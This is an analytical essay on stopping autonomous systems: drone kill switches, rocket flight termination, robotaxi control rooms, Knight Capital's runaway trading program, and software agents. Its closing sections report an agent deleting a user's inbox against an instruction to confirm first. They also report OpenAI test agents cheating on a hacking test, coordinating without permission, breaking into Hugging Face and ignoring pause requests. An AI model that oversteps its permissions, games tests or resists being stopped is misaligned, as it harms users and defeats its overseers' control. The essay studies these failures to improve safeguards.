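- The board was a prototyping board with loose jumper wires, any of which could have failed. An outside specialist found that the workmanship on the switch and the flight controller did not meet even the lowest class of an industry standard.
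- The box had been in another Airspeeder that landed hard the day before. Alauda moved it to the second drone without inspecting the circuit boards.
- Alauda had checked the flight controller's radio signal around the display area, but not the kill switch's. Even for the flight controller, the team carried the box around by hand, so the check did not show whether the drone's aluminium frame blocked the signal.

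The AAIB thought the original loss of control came from either radio interference or a failure on board. Damage or vibration affecting two badly built boards in one box is the more plausible explanation, because interference was less likely to disable two radios on widely separated frequencies. The evidence doesn't rule out two unrelated faults.

The successful ground test also suggests that flight conditions contributed to the failure. At the failure rate used above, the switch would have had about a one in 28 million chance of breaking in the 65 seconds after take-off. Either it was far less reliable than that, or the ground test did not reproduce the vibration and distance of a real flight.

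A working switch might still have been too slow. Cutting the power at the maximum permitted height of 20 metres would bring the drone down in about two seconds. If it was flying straight at the viewing platform from 75 metres away, the time left to activate the switch would be

75/v − 2

where v is its speed in metres a second. At the permitted 11 metres a second, that is 4.8 seconds. At 25, the highest speed in the display, it is only one second. In that time the pilot had to realise that he had lost control and tell his colleague, who then had to type a command into the laptop. The written procedure also told the pilot to try to regain the link first.

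The AAIB thought it would have been safer for the kill switch to trigger automatically as soon as the command link failed. This would have saved time, and it could have worked if the switch's radio was the only problem, but not if the switch's circuit had failed. A normally open relay would also have cut the power if the switch lost its battery.

Alauda chose the normally closed relay so that a broken kill switch would not bring down a working drone. The AAIB judged that a fall inside the closed display area was more acceptable than letting such a large drone fly away. That seems right for Goodwood, where organisers had cleared people from the ground, but the choice would be harder for a drone flying over a crowd.

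Alauda claimed in its safety documents that the drone had "a huge level of built-in technical redundancy". The AAIB said that a kill switch does not provide redundancy, because it makes the drone crash rather than keeping it working after a failure. Alauda also promised a kill switch for every spotter, but there was only one on the day of the flight. The UK Civil Aviation Authority had approved the flights without inspecting the drone. The AAIB recommended that the regulator examine unfamiliar designs and watch a test flight before approving them, and require radio surveys for any safety system that depends on a radio link.

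### Termination without a range officer

At a traditional launch site, a range safety officer tracks the rocket and sends a destruct command by radio if it strays. In an autonomous system, an onboard computer works out the rocket's position from satellite navigation and motion sensors, compares it with limits that engineers loaded before launch, and triggers the explosives if the rocket crosses one. Termination therefore does not depend on a radio command or an officer's reaction time.

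Those seconds matter because thrust keeps moving the place where the wreckage would land. Ignoring air resistance, that place moves at roughly

a × t(fall)

where a is the rocket's horizontal acceleration and t(fall) is how long the wreckage would take to come down. For an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared and a fall of 220 seconds, it moves 4.4 kilometres every second. If an officer takes three seconds to react, the landing place moves about 13 kilometres.

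However, an onboard system can only apply the limits programmed into it. An officer who sees one tracking display disagree with three others might wait, but the computer can wait only if engineers foresaw that kind of disagreement.

SpaceX's Starship had an onboard safety system on its first flight, from Boca Chica, Texas, on 20 April 2023. Leaking propellant caused fires that cut the connection with the rocket's main flight computer, according to Fortune (2023). *Starship after the dust settles* (Foust) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the rocket lost its steering 85 seconds into the flight. The FAA (2023) wrote to the company that the rocket left its expected path and the safety system issued a destruct command, but the rocket broke up only after "an unexpected delay".

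Musk put the delay at about 40 seconds. Foust's article attributes the command to controllers on the ground, but the FAA's letter, which is the better source on this point, attributes it to the onboard system. Tesla Oracle, a website that appears to reproduce SpaceX's statement, also attributes it to the onboard system and puts the break-up at 237 seconds after engine ignition. If both times are right, the system issued its command at about 197 seconds, nearly two minutes after the rocket lost its steering. The system may still have worked correctly, because a rocket can lose its steering and still be on a path that endangers nobody.

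The system issued its command even though the main flight computer had lost its connection, which is good evidence that the system's sensors and decisions were independent of that computer. The failure came after the command. According to Aerospace America, a magazine for aerospace engineers, an explosive cord should have torn the rocket open and ignited its propellant almost instantly. According to the statement on Tesla Oracle, every detonator fired as expected. The explosives they set off were too weak to break up the rocket quickly, so adding more detonators would not have helped. Musk said SpaceX needed more detonation cord, particularly at high altitudes, where thinner air does less to pull a damaged rocket apart.

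Each component could have passed its own test while the system still failed to destroy the rocket in time. In 40 seconds, a rocket travels 4 kilometres for every 100 metres per second of speed. If its engines are still running, the point where it would land can move much farther than that.

SpaceX's accident report listed 63 corrective actions, according to the FAA's letter. They included changes to prevent leaks and fires, a stronger launch pad, extra design reviews, and more analysis and testing of the flight safety system. Before another launch, SpaceX had to show the FAA that it had completed the actions directly tied to public safety. Musk expected requalifying the flight termination system to take the longest, according to *SpaceX should be ready to launch Starship again*.

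Starship flew again on 18 November 2023 with larger explosive charges. OPB's *A ‘successful failure’* (2023) reports that controllers lost contact with the upper stage near the end of its flight, and that SpaceX said the onboard system had triggered. OPB wrote that the larger charges seemed to have worked. One activation is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the charges would work as quickly at every altitude or with both stages still attached, as they were when the system triggered in April.

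### An MQ-9 shot down by its own side

The Airspeeder came down within minutes because its battery was small. The AAIB notes that an experimental aircraft which escaped its operators in Latvia in May 2020 had enough fuel for 90 hours. At about 70 km/h, it could have covered 6,300 kilometres. The authorities closed the airspace around Riga's airport while they searched, and the aircraft turned up in a forest nearly two weeks later.

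The US Air Force faced a similar problem with an armed MQ-9 on 13 September 2009. U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* says that operators lost control of the drone during a combat mission, and it stayed on a course that would take it out of Afghan airspace until a crewed aircraft "took proactive measures" to bring it down. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), which draws on a *New York Times* report about leaked Pentagon documents, says the drone was heading for Tajikistan and repeated attempts to regain control had failed. An F-15E fighter from Bagram Airfield fired a missile that destroyed the drone's engine. The operator regained control at the last minute and steered the drone into a remote mountainside. The Air Force received no reports of civilian injuries or property damage.

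The fighter was about as independent as a stop can be. It had its own crew, sensors, power and weapon, and did not depend on any equipment on the drone. But it was slow and expensive, it could act only because it was close enough to catch the drone, and most operators have nothing like it.

The commanders could not have known before the shot that the link would return and that the operator might then have flown an undamaged drone home. Waiting would have helped only if the link came back before the drone reached the border, and an armed drone entering another country could have caused far more trouble than the loss of one aircraft. The operator chose where the drone came down by steering it into the mountainside, so even a damaged command link was useful after the stop had worked.

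### Stops that trigger wrongly

Cutting the power to a working machine can be as dangerous as failing to stop a faulty one. The day before the Goodwood accident, a faulty battery connection cut power to the other Airspeeder during a test flight, and the hard landing damaged its undercarriage. In July 2020, a drone filming a fire in Shetland became unresponsive and fell 150 feet, reportedly just missing a paramedic. A kill switch triggered by mistake would have the same effect, though no kill switch caused either fall. The AAIB notes that a blunt 5 kg object can kill a person after falling about three metres.

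Requiring several channels to agree can reduce false stops, but it may make the system more likely to miss a real emergency. The table uses the earlier failure rate and yearly tests, on the assumption that each channel triggers falsely once in ten years, that staff repair it within a day, and that channels fail independently.

| Arrangement | Chance of not stopping when needed | False stops |
|---|---|---|
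| One channel | 0.0088 | One in 10 years |
| Two channels, either can stop the machine | 0.0001 | One in 5 years |
| Two channels, both must agree | 0.0174 | One in 18,000 years |
| Three channels, any two must agree | 0.0003 | One in 6,000 years |

Three channels protect well against both failing to stop and stopping wrongly, which justifies their cost on a machine that is dangerous to stop. Shared faults again remove much of the benefit. If a tenth of faults of each kind affected all three channels, the system would fail to stop in about one emergency in 900 and would stop wrongly about once a century.

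Frequent false stops also give people a reason to weaken or disconnect the protection. Uber added a one-second delay to hard braking for this reason before the Tempe crash. A factory crew that loses an hour's production to every false stop has a similar incentive to bypass the switch, which would then not work in a real emergency.

The expected-harm rule for choosing a fallback also applies to a stop. If r is the chance that the machine is really out of control, M the harm from letting it continue, and F the harm from stopping it, stopping is the better choice when

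rM > F

Suppose, on some scale, M is 100 and F is 1 over an empty airfield and 50 over a crowd. The drone should then cut its power over the airfield if the chance that it is out of control exceeds 1 per cent, but over the crowd only if that chance exceeds 50 per cent. A kill switch could apply different limits in different places, but it would need the drone's position, and the Airspeeder carried no satellite navigation.

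## One control room for many machines

A driverless taxi company may have thousands of cars and only a few dozen people to help them remotely. This works while the cars need help rarely and for unrelated reasons. When one event affects many cars, they all need the same few people at the same time.

### Advice and remote driving

The number of cars one person can support depends mostly on what she does for them. A remote driver steers and brakes one car and can't attend to anything else. A remote assistant answers a question, such as whether a lane is closed, while the software keeps driving, so she is free to help another car within seconds.

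Waymo's staff advise its cars but do not watch them. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. A car in an ambiguous situation sends a request, which goes to a free assistant with the right training, who then returns to a shared pool. In a letter to Senator Markey, released with Interiano's letter, Waymo says its software resolves the great majority of these requests before an assistant replies.

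Tesla's letter in the same release describes a wider range of powers. Its assistants can tell a car to edge forward or back, unlock its doors or restart its systems. If nothing else works, they can drive it remotely, but they can take control only when it is moving at 2 mph or less, and cannot exceed 10 mph. Tesla says this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. The car's software has to grant them access first, so they may be unable to move a car whose software has failed.

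The line between advice and driving is not sharp. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool that lets a specially trained assistant move a stopped car out of a lane on a fast road. The assistant can make the car creep forward at 2 mph with its wheels at a fixed angle, which seems closer to driving than to answering a question. Waymo told Markey that nobody had used the tool outside training.

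Markey also asked the companies about crashes and near misses in which remote staff had played a part. Motional reported none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the details as confidential, and Tesla's letter does not answer the question. Zoox referred him to its crash reports to the US road safety regulator, which it said would mention any such role. The letters therefore give almost no basis for comparing the safety of remote advice and remote driving.

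### Why a few people are usually enough

Suppose each of 3,000 cars sends a request every 30 minutes on average, and an assistant takes 30 seconds to answer one. The cars then send 100 requests a minute, and 70 assistants can answer up to 140.

If the requests are independent, the cars that need help more often than usual roughly balance those that need it less. The number of requests per minute has a standard deviation of about 10 (the square root of 100), so it would exceed 140 only about once in eleven days. Erlang C, the formula call centres use to work out how many callers have to wait, predicts that about one in 200 requests would have to wait here.

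Sharing requests among all the assistants greatly shortens the wait. If each assistant looked after her own 43 cars, with the same total workload, a car would wait 75 seconds on average, because some assistants would have several cars waiting while others had none. Waymo gives up part of this advantage by sending each kind of request only to people certified to handle it. Certified staff should give better answers, but when one kind of request surges, only some of the staff may be able to take it.

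### When the requests come together

Now suppose a power cut makes each car send a request every ten minutes. The same seventy assistants receive 300 requests a minute and still clear 140, so the backlog grows by 160 a minute. If λ is the number of requests arriving each minute and c the number the staff can clear, the wait for a new caller after t minutes is

(λ − c)t / c

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new caller |
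|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 1.1 minutes |
| 5 | 800 | 5.7 minutes |
| 10 | 1,600 | 11.4 minutes |

The delay also continues after its cause ends. If requests return after ten minutes to 100 a minute, the assistants can reduce the backlog by only 40 a minute, so clearing it takes another 40 minutes.

Unusual events probably also make each request harder to answer. If an answer takes 45 seconds instead of 30, seventy people can handle only 93 requests a minute, too few even for an ordinary day.

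The table overstates the backlog because a car that is already waiting does not send further requests. With this correction, about 1,000 cars would be stuck after ten minutes instead of 1,600. The number would keep rising towards 1,600, more than half the fleet, and stay there until the power came back. Cars that resolve their own questions would help much more. If half of the 300 requests needed no answer, the backlog would grow by only 10 a minute.

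### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many of its traffic lights out. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* gives the company's account. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

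City officials were asking residents to stay off the streets, and Waymo paused its service in the area. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

The number of crossings alone cannot explain the backlog. Even if all 7,000 had needed a 30-second check, seventy assistants could have completed them in 50 minutes. The requests may have come very close together or taken much longer to answer, or only some of the staff may have been able to handle them. Waymo may also have had fewer people on duty than in February. The 7,000 crossings exclude any cars that stopped at a junction and never got across. Waymo's account does not include the number of requests or the length of the waits, which would help to separate these possibilities.

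Before Waymo published its explanation, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested three possible explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The power cut could have brought down the wireless network, the cars could have rejected the assistants' advice, or the company could have mishandled the queue of requests. The backlog fits the third explanation best, although the others could have contributed.

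Smith noticed that some of the stranded cars were blocking other Waymo cars, so the order in which assistants answer requests matters. Suppose five cars are stuck in a line and the one at the front was the last to send a request. If assistants answer requests in the order they arrive, none of the cars can move until the fifth answer. By the time the front car drives off, the advice to the others may be out of date, and they may have to send new requests. Smith had seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and he thought they could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

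Smith also questioned whether such a car is usually classified correctly. On the standard scale of driving automation, a level 4 car can reach a safe state without a person, while a level 3 car may rely on someone to take over. He argued that a car may belong at level 3 if it pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for an assistant where a human driver would not.

Waymo told Markey that a car which loses contact with its assistants can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. That may not have helped in the blackout, because a car waiting in a queue for an assistant still has a working connection. A designer could close this gap by treating a long wait for an answer, perhaps 20 seconds, like a lost connection.

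After the blackout, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It said the confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and that it was adapting them to a larger fleet. It had already trained more than 25,000 first responders, and it promised to update that training and improve its emergency plans.

Fewer checks should shorten the queue, but they also remove a person's judgement from junctions where the signals are out and drivers are improvising. How much this reduces safety depends on how often assistants had been correcting the cars. Assistants also make mistakes, as the Austin school bus incident showed.

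### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8.57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped (Reuters, in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*). Carscoops (2026) puts the number at around 200 and reports several collisions. Police said nobody was hurt.

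The doors still opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into fast traffic. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* describes a man whose car stopped on an elevated road with lorries passing on both sides. He pressed the car's emergency button but could not reach anyone, and the system kept cutting off his calls. After almost two hours, the car drove itself to the side of the road. He still did not dare to get out until police and an Apollo Go driver arrived after 11 p.m.

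FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) quotes another passenger, who waited ten minutes, pressed the same kind of button and reached customer service in little more than ten seconds. The agent offered a refund, and the passenger opened the door and walked away. A journalist's post that Carscoops reproduces mentions a third passenger, who needed 30 minutes to get through. The waits may have differed because the earliest callers got an answer and later ones found every line busy. A company therefore has to plan for a surge of calls from passengers as well as requests from cars.

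Police attributed the stoppage to a system failure, but only as a preliminary finding. News reports offer two more specific causes:

- **A command from Baidu.** Carscoops cites an unnamed source who said Baidu engineers had told the cars to stop on the spot and collect data. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, drawing on Nikkei Asia and Reuters, presents this as a preliminary finding of the investigation and adds that the engineers acted without authorisation.
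- **A lost link.** 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, attributes the stoppage to a break in communication with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a fallback that halted the cars where they were. Apollo Go's customer service also told passengers that there was a network fault.

In April, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said the authorities would publish their findings, and NOWnews expected a final report by the end of May. On 5 September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause.

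The evidence for both explanations is thin. The first relies on unnamed sources, and the commentary gives no source for the second. Unlike unrelated faults, either could explain why so many cars stopped together. Both also fit the car that later drove to the side of the road, since Baidu could have withdrawn a command or restored a link.

The two explanations would call for different fixes. If engineers sent the command to stop, the cars received and obeyed it, so the failure lay in the decision to send it and in where the cars stopped. Baidu would then need tighter control over who can stop the fleet. If the link failed, the cars would need a better fallback.

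The Chinese government responded by suspending new licences for level 4 vehicles, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* says companies could not add driverless taxis to their fleets, start new trials or expand to more cities, though Reuters could not verify this. Existing services elsewhere could continue. The authorities also told local governments and companies to carry out safety reviews.

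In June, officials completed the draft of a mandatory national standard for automated driving. According to 凤凰网, it requires a car to cope by itself when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. The requirement would deal with a lost link or an overloaded control room, but it would do less about a mistaken command from a company's own engineers, because the command would arrive over a working link and the car would have no obvious way to detect the mistake.

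Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April. By 3 August passengers could order cars again in three districts, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). FintecDaily describes the districts as suburban and away from the busiest roads, and reports that some users in one of them waited a long time without getting a car. Restarting with a small service on quieter roads limits the damage from another stoppage, even if the cause remains unknown to the public.

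### Stopping a whole fleet

A company needs a way to stop all its cars at once. If a software update made them ignore red lights, for example, stopping them one at a time would take too long. But stopping a whole fleet can be dangerous even when stopping one car carries little risk.

Suppose that at any moment 2 per cent of cars are somewhere a sudden stop would be dangerous, such as a fast road or a level crossing. An operator who stops one car has a 98 per cent chance of avoiding such a place. If she stops 1,000 cars, about 20 of them will be in one. The chance that none of them is, if their positions are independent, is

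0.98^1000

or about one in 600 million. Getting the cars moving again also creates a surge of work. If each needs five minutes of an assistant's time, seventy assistants will take about 71 minutes to deal with all of them.

An order to pull over and park, like the one Waymo gave in San Francisco, is usually safer than an order to stop on the spot. But the car needs its driving software to pull over, so the order is a poor choice when that software is the reason for stopping.

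The company could also stagger the stops. If it stopped 20 cars a minute, 1,000 cars would take 50 minutes. The average car would drive for another 25 minutes, for a total of about 417 hours across all the cars. In that time, a fault that causes one crash in every 10,000 hours would be expected to cause 0.04 extra crashes, but one that causes a crash every 100 hours would be expected to cause about four. Staggering therefore suits a mild fault, but a severe one may justify stopping every car at once, even if that blocks the roads. Either way, the operator could begin with empty cars on quiet streets and let cars on fast roads reach an exit, unless they are in immediate danger.

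Engineers could try each routine command on a few cars before sending it to the rest. If a data-collection command did cause the Wuhan stoppage, sending it to five cars first would have blocked the road in five places at most, and the engineers could then have withdrawn it. The control software could also require a second person's approval before stopping more than a set number of cars in a minute. This would delay a large emergency stop, so the second person would have to be on duty whenever the fleet is operating.

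### More staff, more autonomy or an earlier pause

Hiring enough people for the worst day is expensive. In the blackout example, the company would need 150 assistants to keep up with 300 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, with 100 requests a minute, each would be busy only a third of the time.

Calling in extra people when a surge begins costs less but takes time. If 80 more assistants log in after ten minutes, 1,600 requests will already be waiting, and the larger team can only stop the backlog from growing. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are, and that it can bring in more of them, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of cars available. Transferring work helps when one centre loses power or has to evacuate for a fire drill, but it does little when the whole fleet needs help, because every centre is busy.

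Greater autonomy reduces the number of requests, and it still helps if the link fails. The companies claim progress but publish few figures. Waymo says it has materially reduced its requests per mile, though it does not give the rate. Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent. That suggests its cars have become better at getting round such obstacles, but the change in share does not show how far the total has fallen.

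Improving the cars only for ordinary days can also leave the control room less able to handle a blackout. Suppose better software cuts normal requests from 100 a minute to 20, and the company reduces its staff from 70 to 14, so each assistant is as busy as before. If the software is no better at handling a blackout, the cars still send 300 requests a minute during one, but the remaining staff can clear only 28. The backlog then grows by 272 a minute instead of 160. Bainbridge's warning about individual operators also applies to a whole control room that is left with only the hardest work and fewer people to do it.

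Suspending the service earlier would keep the backlog smaller. The company could recognise the surge almost at once, since 300 requests in a minute are far outside the normal variation around 100. If a pause after five minutes brought requests back to the normal rate, 800 would be waiting instead of 1,600, and the assistants would clear them in 20 minutes instead of 40. But a pause can add to the surge if cars need help to park.

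A pause also takes away transport when people may badly need it. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover overwhelmed assistants, lost communications and a public that depends on driverless cars. Smith wants local officials involved because he considers them among the best informed people in the field but also the least powerful. He also says that cities' first responders are in effect subsidising the companies when they deal with these cars.

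The most useful improvement is probably a car that can get out of the way without an answer from the control room. Interiano writes that Aurora's driverless trucks must remain safe if nobody responds to a request, for example by pulling off the freeway. This is easier for the software than resolving every unusual situation. A long queue of requests also does much less harm if the cars are waiting at the kerb, and a company can suspend its service early only if its cars can park. There will not always be a free space within reach, particularly in a gridlocked city. A company could measure how often its cars manage to park by withholding answers from a few of them on quiet roads, with someone on board to take over, and recording where they stop.

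## Stopping software that acts on its own

A program can continue to cause harm after it is shut down, whereas a car does little further harm once parked. The program may already have sent hundreds of requests to other computers, which can go on carrying them out.

### What a stop has to cover

Suppose the park office uses a software agent, a program that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal, to manage bookings for the picnic area. The agent misreads a weather warning and starts refunding every booking for the summer. It sends 50 refunds a minute to a payment service, which pays out 10 a minute. After 20 minutes the keeper notices and shuts the agent down. By then it has ordered 1,000 refunds and the service has paid 200. The other 800 are still in the queue, and the service will keep paying them for another 80 minutes.

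A complete stop has five parts:

| Part | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Halt the running program | The agent keeps ordering refunds |
| Withdraw its credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let it use other systems) | A restarted agent, or anyone who has copied the keys, can carry on |
| Cancel queued actions | The service pays the remaining 800 refunds |
| Stop other copies | A backup copy takes over when the first one goes silent |
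| Reverse the effects where possible | The bookings stay cancelled and the money stays paid |

Stopping the program may not be permanent, because many companies use a second program to restart any important one that crashes. The second program keeps a website running overnight, but it could also restart an agent that someone has just shut down.

Withdrawing credentials is often the best first step, because it affects every copy of the software that uses them, including copies that nobody has found. If there are 20 copies and staff have a 95 per cent chance of finding each one, the chance of finding them all is only about 36 per cent. But some services accept a digital key until it expires, without checking whether it has been withdrawn. A payment service may also check an agent's authority only when a refund request arrives, so refunds already in the queue would still be paid.

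A sudden halt can also do damage. If the agent is moving money between two accounts, it may have withdrawn the money from one but not yet deposited it in the other. The keeper could ask the agent to finish its current step, then cut it off after five seconds whether or not it has finished. A category 1 emergency stop similarly slows a machine before removing the power.

Some effects are permanent. The office can restore the bookings from a backup, but it can't unsend an email. Holding every refund for an hour before paying it would have let the keeper cancel all 1,000, but customers with genuine refunds would also have had to wait.

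### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a faulty program that its staff could not quickly stop. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

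The program was a router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. Knight had updated it for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that started that morning, but a technician had missed one of the eight servers. That server still held Power Peg, old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Orders for the new scheme carried a marker that had once activated Power Peg. The marker activated the new code on the seven updated servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

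Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function without testing whether Power Peg still worked. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders to the exchanges long after it had filled the customers' orders.

The faulty code received 212 customer orders and, in about 45 minutes, turned them into more than 4 million trades, or roughly 19,000 for each order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

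Staff had a chance to find the fault before the market opened at 9.30 a.m. Starting at 8.01, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Once the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts. The account had a limit of $2 million, but their monitoring screen did not display it. The screen also sent no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. The account combined positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the large positions had come from.

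Knight had not connected the account's limit to anything that could stop the orders. If the $6.65 billion of unwanted positions had built up evenly, they would have grown by about $2.5 million a second and passed the limit in less than one second. At that rate, an automatic cut-off at $200 million, a hundred times the limit, would have acted after about 81 seconds. If losses were proportional to the positions, Knight would have lost about $14 million. No human supervisor could have acted that quickly with the late and incomplete information on the screen. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

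Instead, the technology staff looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix the fault, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The SEC found that this made things worse, because new orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. If orders were spread evenly across the eight servers, the fault had affected one new order in eight before the change and could affect all of them afterwards.

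Undoing the latest change often makes sense after a software fault, but it is safe only if the previous version is safe. Knight could have disconnected the router from the exchanges without diagnosing the fault, but it had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and none to guide staff through a serious incident. Disconnecting it would have delayed legitimate orders, since the router handled at least 1 per cent of trading in US-listed shares. But Knight ultimately lost an average of about $10 million for each minute of faulty trading, so even a costly interruption would probably have been worthwhile.

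Disconnecting would have left Knight holding the shares it had already bought, and it would still have had to sell them at the prices other traders offered.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access (SEC, 2013). The payment was less than 3 per cent of what the accident had already cost the firm.

### When "stop" is only text

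Knight's router ran fixed code, so nobody could have expected it to respond to a typed request. Agents built on language models, which generate text in response to other text, accept instructions in ordinary language. Typing "stop" to one can therefore look like pressing a stop button.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting. It began deleting her inbox anyway. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post that PC Gamer (2026) reproduces, adding that she had to run to her desktop computer, a Mac mini.

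The way such agents work explains why a typed command can fail:

1. A control program collects the user's task, any standing instructions, earlier messages and the results of earlier actions into one long text.
2. The language model reads the text and generates the next step, such as a request to delete a message.
3. The control program carries out that step and adds the result to the text.
4. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the control program ends it.

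Unless the control program handles "stop" separately, the word is just one more line in the model's input. If the model has just requested the deletion of 500 messages in a single step, the control program may finish that step before the model processes the new line. The model then generates its next step from the whole text, and a long record of completed deletions may influence that step more than a short instruction to stop. The deletions can therefore continue even if the model has no tendency to resist being shut down.

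The model can also lose an earlier instruction. It can read only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the control program may drop the oldest text or replace it with a summary. If the summary leaves out "confirm before acting", the model has no record of that rule.

Yue had used OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks without trouble, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. If her real inbox was much larger, the control program may have had to shorten the text for the first time. The weeks of success would then have been poor evidence that OpenClaw would work safely on the real inbox, because the test never reached the condition that caused the failure.

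A standing instruction also has to work at every step. A model that is 99.9 per cent likely to follow "ask before deleting" at each step has about a 61 per cent chance of following it through 500 steps, if the steps are independent. They probably aren't, because a model that has lost the instruction is likely to keep ignoring it.

Yue had told the agent to get her approval before each action, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but it could still delete messages without it. The mail service could enforce the rule by refusing any deletion until she clicked a button. An agent that only sorts messages could run without permission to delete them. If it does need to delete, moving messages to a folder that empties after 30 days would leave time to reverse a mistake.

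A designer can make a typed stop command more reliable by having the control program intercept it and end the cycle itself, instead of passing the word to the model. The program would need to check for the command during long actions as well as between steps, and the phone would still need a working connection to the computer. Ordinary text remains useful for finer instructions, such as "stop deleting, but finish the reply to the school", but it is a poor choice for the stop command, which must always work.

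### Who knew about OpenAI's agents, and who could stop them

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had not intended this. The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability and looking for ways to cheat on it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages without permission, about 700 of which joined the attack.

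OpenAI's technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describe what its staff knew before and after the attack.

| Date | What people knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | The significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced a security alert to a hacking test | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
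| 5 July | Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI had repaired the weakness it knew about | Resumed the tests |
| 13 July | Hugging Face knew of an intruder | Locked the remaining agents out |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity | Began stopping the tests |
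| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test from running |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier signs as ones the company missed or failed to act on. The clearest failure to act was the response to the 27 June alert. Staff investigated the activity and traced it to the right test, but decided not to stop it. On 5 July they withdrew the agents' credentials, but treated the problem as a security fault in one service. The agents were exchanging messages again within a day or so of the restart.

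While the attack was under way, Hugging Face knew about it and could close its own systems, but had no way to halt the agents. OpenAI could have halted them but did not know they were attacking anyone.

A large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped simultaneously at about 1.30 a.m. on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended them but could not establish why. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack for another eight days, so it is unlikely that anyone ended them to protect Hugging Face.

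After Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, agents turned to OpenAI's own network and were active there until 19 July. The lockout protected Hugging Face but did not stop the attackers. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

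This account of who knew what depends heavily on OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research. They studied the agents' behaviour, and their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response. OpenAI had an interest in presenting its failures as fixed, but it had little reason to invent the advice of 27 June, which reflects badly on the company.

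The agents' messages also show that a typed command from another agent could take the place of a human order. One agent hesitated because its plan went beyond its task. Another then wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as though it had been authorised. Nothing guaranteed that a request to stop would have any effect. Some agents obeyed a written request to hold, but one complained that others had ignored its requests to pause.

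### Containing the agents

OpenAI's response from 19 July covered all five parts of a software stop. OpenAI ended the active tests, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, blocked the test from running again, shut down other copies of the model, and began rebuilding the systems the agents had compromised. Nobody could reverse the copying of Hugging Face's private code and data, but OpenAI worked to remove material the agents had stored on another company's public platform.

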